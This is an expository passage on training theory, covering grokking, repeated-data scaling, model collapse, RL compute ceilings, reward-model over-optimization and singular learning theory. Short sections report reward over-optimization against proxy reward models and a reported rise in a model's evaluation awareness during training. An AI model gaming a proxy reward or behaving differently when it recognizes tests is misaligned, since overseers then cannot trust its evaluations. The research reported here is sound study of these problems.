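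Weight decay is another reason the weights move. Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network needs larger weights to store each answer separately than to use the same computation for all of them. Both approaches fit the training data, but decay penalizes the larger weights and gradually shifts the network to the shared computation. Since decay acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, this shift can come long after the network has fitted the data. The two explanations are compatible, since decay can push a network out of the lazy regime.

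A larger network can store more answers, which might suggest that grokking becomes more common with scale. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested how it depends on size, using two-layer transformers of different widths that learned division modulo a prime. They measured the time a network needs to generalize and, separately, the time it needs to memorize the same number of random answers. Memorization time $T$ depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the network's storage capacity that the answers fill:

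$$T \approx 12\,e^{11f}\ \text{epochs}$$

Memorizing answers that fill half of a network's capacity takes about 3,000 epochs, while memorizing answers that fill a tenth takes fewer than 40. Memorization time therefore falls as networks grow, because the same answers fill less of their capacity. Generalization time also falls, but less steeply. A small network generalizes first, without delay, even if it has room to memorize everything, while a larger one memorizes first and generalizes later, which is called grokking. The network size at which the two times are equal tracked the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

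More data has the opposite effect. Song and Ye predicted from experiments on smaller primes that no network of any size would grok consistently on primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee grokking, at least on this task.

### Does it happen in language models?

Most language models are trained on each text only about once, so they can't show the original form of grokking, in which a model generalizes long after memorizing a fixed training set. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for something similar in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints from its pretraining and counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow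 instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

One study of a mixture-of-experts language model found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times. Accuracy on the most similar test questions improved later, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned late. The model's choice of experts for each text kept changing after the loss had levelled off, and it came to use more similar experts for similar texts.

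This is good evidence that a model can keep changing after its training loss flattens, but it is weaker evidence of grokking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in a single pass, a text can have a low loss before the model has trained on it. This is already generalization by the usual definition. The comparison also pairs next-token loss with accuracy on a different task, and mainly uses questions the model ended up answering correctly. Such a selection would probably show some delayed rise in accuracy even if the model improved steadily.

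Some writers nevertheless hope that grokking could help once developers run out of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training much longer on the same data might overcome that shortage. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes training extremely large models on small, carefully chosen data sets at very high learning rates, but rates the idea "unlikely". Neither proposal has evidence from a large language model, and experiments with repeated text have so far found more ordinary behaviour.

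### How much is repeated text worth?

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold each year. Five years at these rates would bring about a thousand times as much compute but only 16% more text. Developers could then no longer use the law for fresh data to decide how to spend their compute.

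Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, many of them repeated. For a given amount of compute, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Beyond that, as Muennighoff and colleagues found over 400 runs, the value of additional compute eventually decays to zero. Their formula, which Lyu (2026) sets out in a lecture, converts $K$ epochs on $D$ tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

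$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\left[1 + R\left(1-e^{-(K-1)/R}\right)\right],\qquad R \approx 15.4$$

| Epochs | Worth in fresh data sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 16.1 |
| Infinitely many | 16.4 |

Under this formula, repeating the data infinitely many times has the same effect as one pass over about 16 times as much text. With the refitted data exponent for language, 0.366, that would reduce the data term of the loss to a little over a third of its value after one pass.

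The last rows are the least reliable because the formula never predicts that another epoch will raise the loss, whereas Kim and colleagues saw the loss rise after too many epochs. They report that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of this discrepancy and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* isolates overfitting in a single coefficient and finds that strong weight decay reduces that coefficient by about 70%.

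Lyu also doubts that repeating data is equally useful for data sets of every size. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan and colleagues (2026) find that its usefulness varies with size in linear regression, and experiments on language models support this. In one of the cases they analyse, which Wen summarizes in a talk, repeated data is almost as useful as new data as long as the number of epochs grows more slowly than the logarithm of the data size. But if the useful number of epochs were proportional to that logarithm, going from a billion tokens to a trillion would raise it by only a third, say from four to a little over five.

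The best number of epochs also depends on the price of text and the stage of training. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and a co-author, 2026) derives an allocation that matches the compute-optimal rule for fresh data when text is free, and shifts to smaller data sets and more epochs as text becomes expensive. In fine-tuning, many more epochs can help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 worked solutions than after one epoch on 51,200, with the same number of updates. This result is weak evidence about how often pretraining can repeat its text, because a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

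### Infinite compute, finite text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary settings, training for more epochs or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

They then tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay together for each size. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with size. For $N$ in billions of parameters, it followed

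$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

At 1.4 billion parameters, the size of the largest model trained, this gives a loss of 3.47, which is only about 0.04 above the estimated limit for an infinitely large model. That limit is more trustworthy than the irreducible loss in a scaling law for fresh data because the extrapolation is short, but it is based on only four model sizes.

Unlimited compute can be used to train more models as well as larger ones. Kim and colleagues also trained several models with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. The excess loss fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of models.

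| What grows without bound | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of models with 300 million parameters each | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 |
| Both number and size | 3.17 |

An average of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimate for one infinitely large model. When the settings are tuned for averaging, each model trains for more epochs with less weight decay, so it overfits more. This makes sense because averaging removes errors that differ between models, so these errors do less harm in a group than in a single model.

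These results are the reverse of what Vyas and colleagues found with fresh data, where a single wide network beat an average of narrow ones. They are also hard to reconcile with the feature-learning limit, in which random initial weights have no effect on an infinitely wide network. If that held here, averaging over initial weights would not improve very large models. But in these experiments, varying the initial weights alone provided most of the benefit, and the fits predict that a large benefit remains at infinite size. The benefit might disappear at sizes beyond 1.4 billion parameters, or models that grow with these settings might not approach the feature-learning limit at all. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they didn't measure how the networks' learned functions changed with width.

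Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens. With 200 million tokens, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the joint estimate of 3.17. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text, so most of the gain doesn't depend on extrapolation. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage continues at larger scales, but those curves are fitted to the results of other fits. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 9,000 times as much text as the largest of these data sets.

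Extrapolating the same curves gives a loss of around 1.9 with unlimited text. With only 200 million tokens, the loss levels off at 3.17 using the best method so far, even with unlimited compute. Better methods may lower this number, but the text contains limited information about the language, and further training doesn't add any.

### Training on a model's own output

A developer who runs out of text can use a model to generate more. But if each new model trains only on the previous model's output, quality may degrade from one generation to the next, a problem researchers call model collapse.

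A small calculation shows why. Suppose each "model" is an estimate of a single unknown number. The first averages $n$ measurements with a variance of 1, so its squared error is $1/n$ on average. It then generates $n$ artificial measurements, centred on its own estimate, and the second model averages those. Every generation adds an independent error of the same size, so after $k$ generations the expected squared error is

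$$\frac{k}{n}$$

which grows without bound. Rare things also disappear. A word that makes up one in $n$ of a model's output has a 37% chance of not occurring at all among the next $n$ words. If it doesn't occur, a model that only counts words will never produce it again.

Now suppose that each generation keeps all the earlier data and adds its own $n$ measurements. The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so it shifts the average by an error with variance $1/(i^2n)$. The expected squared error is

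$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{k^2}\right) < \frac{1.65}{n}$$

When each model's output is added to the training data, the real data and its rare words remain in the training set, and the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. When the output replaces the earlier data, the error is already twice that of the first model in the second generation.

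This comparison is a little unfair, because a model in the tenth generation trains on ten times as much data if all the data is kept. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), the most optimistic study they cite on self-generated data, because its comparisons matched neither compute nor data. In the simple calculation, correcting for this changes the size of the error but not the conclusion. If each generation trains on only $n$ measurements, drawn at random from the accumulated pool, its expected squared error still stays below about $3.3/n$.

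Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on the 200 million real tokens, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model clearly did better than the first, and its loss was about the same as the 3.43 they estimate for a single infinitely large model. When a group of eight models with a loss of 3.32 generated the text instead, a single model with 300 million parameters reached 3.36.

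The generated text can't contain new facts about the source, so these gains must come from better use of the real text. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in which a student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much as averaging two models would. If the theory is right, the gains should have the same limit as those from averaging. The experiment covers one generation of students, so it doesn't show what would happen if students repeatedly became teachers.

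## Does reinforcement learning approach a limit of its own?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's probabilities for its possible outputs are called its policy. Unlike pretraining text, which stays the same as the model changes, the answers used in later updates depend on earlier ones, so results about fixed data or an endless supply of text don't carry over directly. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists extending training theories to this setting among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

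### Convergence can take very long

A softmax policy gives each possible action an adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the right one. Gradient flow on the two scores gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1, so training always moves towards the right answer and approaches certainty. But it starts slowly if the right answer is rare. Raising $p$ to one half takes 54 units of time if $p$ starts at 1%, and about 500,000 if it starts at one in a million.

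For tasks with many successive decisions, theorists have also proved convergence to a near-optimal policy, provided that the policy has a separate score for every action in every state and that each step uses the exact gradient. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that the number of steps can nevertheless reach

$$\frac1\eta\,|S|^{\,2^{\Omega\left(1/(1-\gamma)\right)}}$$

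Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\eta$ is again the learning rate. A reward $k$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, so the horizon, or how many steps ahead matter, is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". The number of states is therefore raised to a power that grows exponentially with the horizon, even from a reasonable starting policy.

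The bound is a worst case and doesn't predict how long language models take to converge. They share parameters between situations, and pretraining often gives right answers a reasonable probability from the start. But the bound means that a run can be far from its limit even when a theorem guarantees convergence, which matters for safety arguments that assume the run has converged.

Real training also has to estimate the gradient from samples. A common method has the model write 16 answers to each problem and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all 16 answers are wrong 98% of the time. They then all get the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

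### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance depends on compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. After an initial phase, the share of correct answers, $R$, followed a saturating curve:

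$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute and $R_0$ is the starting score. $A$ is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the gain has been made, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The model and the set of problems stay fixed, so the ceiling is the score that endless training on the same problems would approach, with new answers each time.

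The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000, with a ceiling of 0.645, closely predicted the rest. The match is good evidence that the training was stable, but it was a fairly easy test of the formula. With the fitted values $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$, the model had made 93% of the gain it would make at the ceiling after 50,000 hours, and 98% by the end. The whole gain can't exceed 0.645, so the last 50,000 hours should have added at most about 0.03. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the error margin on a fitted ceiling at 0.02, based on three repeated runs.

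A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, but the ceiling dropped to 0.74 when the fit began at 5,000 hours. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times. It is clearly the better choice here, but the ceiling still depends on the chosen formula, as the irreducible loss does in pretraining.

Some changes to the recipe raised the fitted ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
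|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer, in an early recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger, mixture-of-experts model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The form of the loss function also affected the ceiling, while the reward normalization method mainly affected speed. A higher ceiling can come with slower progress. According to the fitted curves, the run with the smaller batch had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and the run with the larger batch only 21%, so an early comparison could easily favour the run with the lower ceiling.

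However, effects on the ceiling and effects on speed are hard to separate cleanly. Khatri and colleagues classify the selection of training problems as affecting speed, but in one of their experiments, dropping problems that the model already solved raised the ceiling. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the ceiling depends on how training handles answers from slightly outdated versions of the model. Once they had combined all their preferred choices, undoing any single one changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and individual components don't each add a fixed amount to it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise uses the formula as an aid to interpreting results, not as a universal law.

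### Later tests of the curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two separate runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off. Predictions were accurate for mathematics and average scores, but less accurate for coding and planning.

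They also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas closely approximate a short stretch of the true curve. A good fit over a limited range is therefore little evidence of a ceiling. The straight line can't continue forever either, since no score can exceed 100%.

The result of reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss also predicted the fitted ceiling, but they could estimate that ceiling only for models with 20 million parameters.

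Games allow longer extrapolations. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them with a version of chess's Elo system. Two agents are compared on a game level, and the one with the higher score wins. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, so an agent should win about 80% of comparisons against one trained with a tenth of the compute. At a hundred times the compute used for the fit, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. The predictions are still close enough to be useful, but the error could be an early sign that Elo gains from added compute are shrinking.

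In one of the games, Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute. The larger of two models was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight, then gave that up for the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. Swapping one skill for another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law covers all reinforcement learning.

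### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A ceiling might depend on what the model could already do before reinforcement learning. One way to investigate this is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p$ is the chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt, its contribution is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these chances to 100% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 50%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

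*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in real models. Training helped when models had few attempts at a problem but reduced the range of problems they solved with many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on abilities it already has. ProRL, another 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and, according to Khatri and colleagues, found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

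Cheng and colleagues observed both outcomes. Usually, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which supports the view that training concentrates existing abilities. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

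Cheng and colleagues worked out where training ends in a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of strategies. The objective includes a small penalty on KL divergence, the average of $\ln(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over the new policy's outputs, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original one. Suppose a model uses three strategies with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last two work. The table shows what happens as training continues forever.

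| | Fails | Works | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Limit with a vanishingly small penalty | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Limit with no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The order of the limits matters. If training runs forever with a small penalty, and the penalty then shrinks to zero, the working strategies keep their original proportions. But the more common working strategy takes over completely if the penalty is zero from the start, because training strengthens it faster. Khatri and colleagues' main recipe has no such penalty.

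This kind of reweighting can raise or lower pass@1,024 without creating any new strategies, so neither result settles the dispute. The theory can't rule out new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies and can't represent one built by combining others. There may also be no sharp boundary between a rare ability and a missing one. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, but an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost never be sampled in practice, so neither a user nor a training method that relies on samples is likely to find it.

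### When the reward is only a proxy

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but for many tasks the reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Optimizing too far for this model's reward can produce answers that people like less, a problem researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and the original reward set to zero, they found

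$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up constants $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

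Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies allowed higher gold rewards. A larger policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

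The reinforcement-learning formula also fits some methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Better reward models don't necessarily prevent overoptimization. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests than those that don't, but often do worse when a policy trains against them.

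Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

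where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the data are fixed, the gain has a ceiling however far optimization goes. If $K$ grows in proportion to $\ln M$, the bound has no ceiling, but it rises extremely slowly. Doubling it when $2pM$ is a thousand requires increasing that number to a trillion.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy, and the gold reward came from a model instead of people.

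### Changes that don't show in the reward

Even an accurate reward measures only what it scores. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. A reward curve does not show this change, because two policies that give equally good answers earn the same reward whether or not they recognize tests. The reward could therefore level off while evaluation awareness kept rising.

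The example with three strategies shows how a property can spread without being rewarded. With no KL penalty, one of two equally successful strategies grows from 30% of answers to 100%, only because it was more common at the start. Any habit that comes with this strategy spreads too. Nobody has shown that this happened in the OpenAI run, but reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour in this way without any sign of it in the reward.

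## Which of the solutions that fit the data does training select?

Many networks can have the same training loss, or earn the same reward, and still give different answers on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory derives such a bias from the shape of the loss around each solution. But the theory describes Bayesian sampling, not gradient descent, whose result can depend on chance.

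### Equal loss, different answers

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, study transformers that have to recognize correctly nested brackets. One algorithm checks the nesting, while another only checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both classify every training example correctly, but only the second accepts the string `)(`, which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order.

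Usually, far more than two solutions fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) trained networks with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, then tested them on 100 new images. There are $2^{100}$, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the new images, and networks of this size could fit the training set together with any of them. Only about 167,000 of these labellings have at most three errors. Yet the trained networks made fewer than two errors on average, so something other than the training loss must favour the accurate labellings.

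Training favours simple solutions partly because networks with random weights compute simple functions much more often than complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely each labelling of the test images would be if weights were drawn at random and kept only when they fit the training set. Labellings with few errors were many orders of magnitude more likely than those with many. The labellings with few errors also tended to be simpler, in the sense that fewer images lay close to the boundary between the classes.

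### How much room does a solution have?

This way of choosing weights is a form of Bayesian sampling. The more general version draws weights $w$ from a starting distribution, the prior, and keeps them with probability proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. With the usual loss of $-\ln p$, this factor is the probability the network assigns to all the training answers together, so the weights that remain follow the Bayesian posterior.

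A solution can have a large share of the posterior because its loss is low or because many nearby weights do almost as well. Two losses with two parameters each show how much the amount of such nearby weights can differ. The loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is zero only at the origin, while $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The table gives the fraction of the square $[-1,1]^2$ where each loss is below a tolerance $\epsilon$.

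| $\epsilon$ | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $w_1^2w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the area is proportional to $\epsilon$. For the other loss, it is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ times a slowly changing logarithm. In general, the volume near a solution shrinks roughly as

$$\text{volume} \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

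and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second. Wang and Murfet interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large. A lower value means a more degenerate solution, one that leaves the weights more freedom.

When the directions are independent, their contributions to $\lambda$ add up. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a completely flat one contributes nothing (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*).

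In a regular model, where each function has only one setting of the parameters and the loss curves upward in every direction, $\lambda$ is therefore half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, meaning that different weights can give the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models, in which $\lambda$ can be much smaller than half the parameter count.

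### Trading accuracy against simplicity

To find a solution's share of the posterior, note that $e^{-n\epsilon}$ is tiny once $\epsilon$ is well above $1/n$. Only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the solution's loss contribute much, and their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The total is therefore about $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

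Of two solutions, the one with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Free energy has a loss term that grows in proportion to the number of examples and a complexity term that grows only with the logarithm of that number, so loss matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but a $\lambda$ 5 higher. The table compares the two penalties.

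| Examples | Simpler solution: extra loss, $0.01n$ | More accurate solution: extra complexity, $5\ln n$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simpler |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simpler |
| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | About even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the more accurate |

The simpler solution has the advantage up to about 4,200 examples, after which the more accurate one quickly replaces it. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the crossover by a few hundred examples.

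The change can come much later in a large model. If the two solutions differed by a million in $\lambda$ and by only 0.0001 in loss, the crossover would be at about 260 billion examples. (Tokens in a text aren't independent examples, so this number doesn't translate directly into tokens.)

If both solutions have exactly the same loss, the preference between them depends only on $\lambda$, and the odds in favour of the simpler one are $n$ to the power of the difference in $\lambda$. With a difference of 5 and 4,200 examples, the odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1. More data of the same kind strengthens this preference. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider the case in which the simpler solution is a cruder version of what the developers intended. More examples eventually correct this only if the intended solution has a lower loss on them.

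"Simple" here means having a low $\lambda$. This coefficient depends on the architecture and the training data, so a rule that is easy to state in words need not be simple in this sense. Wang and Murfet used the dependence on data to influence which algorithm networks learn in the bracket task. They calculated how each training example affects the $\lambda$ of both algorithms and reweighted the examples to favour one of them. After retraining, the proportion of networks that used each algorithm shifted as intended.

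### Measuring the coefficient during training

The true $\lambda$ of a large transformer is unknown, so researchers estimate it. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes gradient steps with added noise, so that the weights wander around the solution. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\,\big(\text{average loss during the walk} - L(w^*)\big)$$

where a larger $\tau$ keeps the walk closer to low loss. In a direction with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, the average rise in loss is $1/(2\tau)$ whatever the curvature $h$, so the direction contributes 1/2, as it should.

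The method also pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. Without this pull, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the posterior could spread over many different solutions, and the result would no longer describe the trained network. But the pull also lowers the estimate. If it holds each weight within a distance of about $r$, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\tau r^2h}{1+\tau r^2h}$$

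When $\tau r^2h$ is 1, this is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Estimates are therefore more useful for comparing networks under the same settings than as absolute values.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Lau and colleagues found that some models trained under different settings had similar training losses but different estimated coefficients.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 on a toy model of superposition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says this verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the link to stages of ordinary training a conjecture. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient as small transformers trained and found that it marked stages of learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe small language models as progressing from pairs of neighbouring words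 to longer phrases, and then to structures such as induction, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended these measurements to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Networks with a higher estimate needed finer rounding, as the theory predicts. The relation was almost linear over a large range of checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.98$).

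This is a useful independent check, but both quantities rise during training, which makes a close correlation easier to obtain. The theory also concerns very small increases in loss, whereas an increase of 0.5 is about three times Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refitted constants. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values.

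Ji and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers had applied the method and its relatives to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. But they also found that in Pythia-1B, the usual settings let each weight move by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

They therefore measured the curvature of each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 checkpoints, within a region where predictions stayed the same. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in how much the model relied on it to match brackets (median correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the measurement can't yet reliably show when a particular mechanism forms.

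### Is gradient descent like Bayesian sampling?

This matters for real training only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis, not a theorem. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would sample from the posterior if the gradient noise were equally strong in all directions, stayed constant throughout training and had the right overall size. These conditions can fail badly. For instance, when a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, every example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears.

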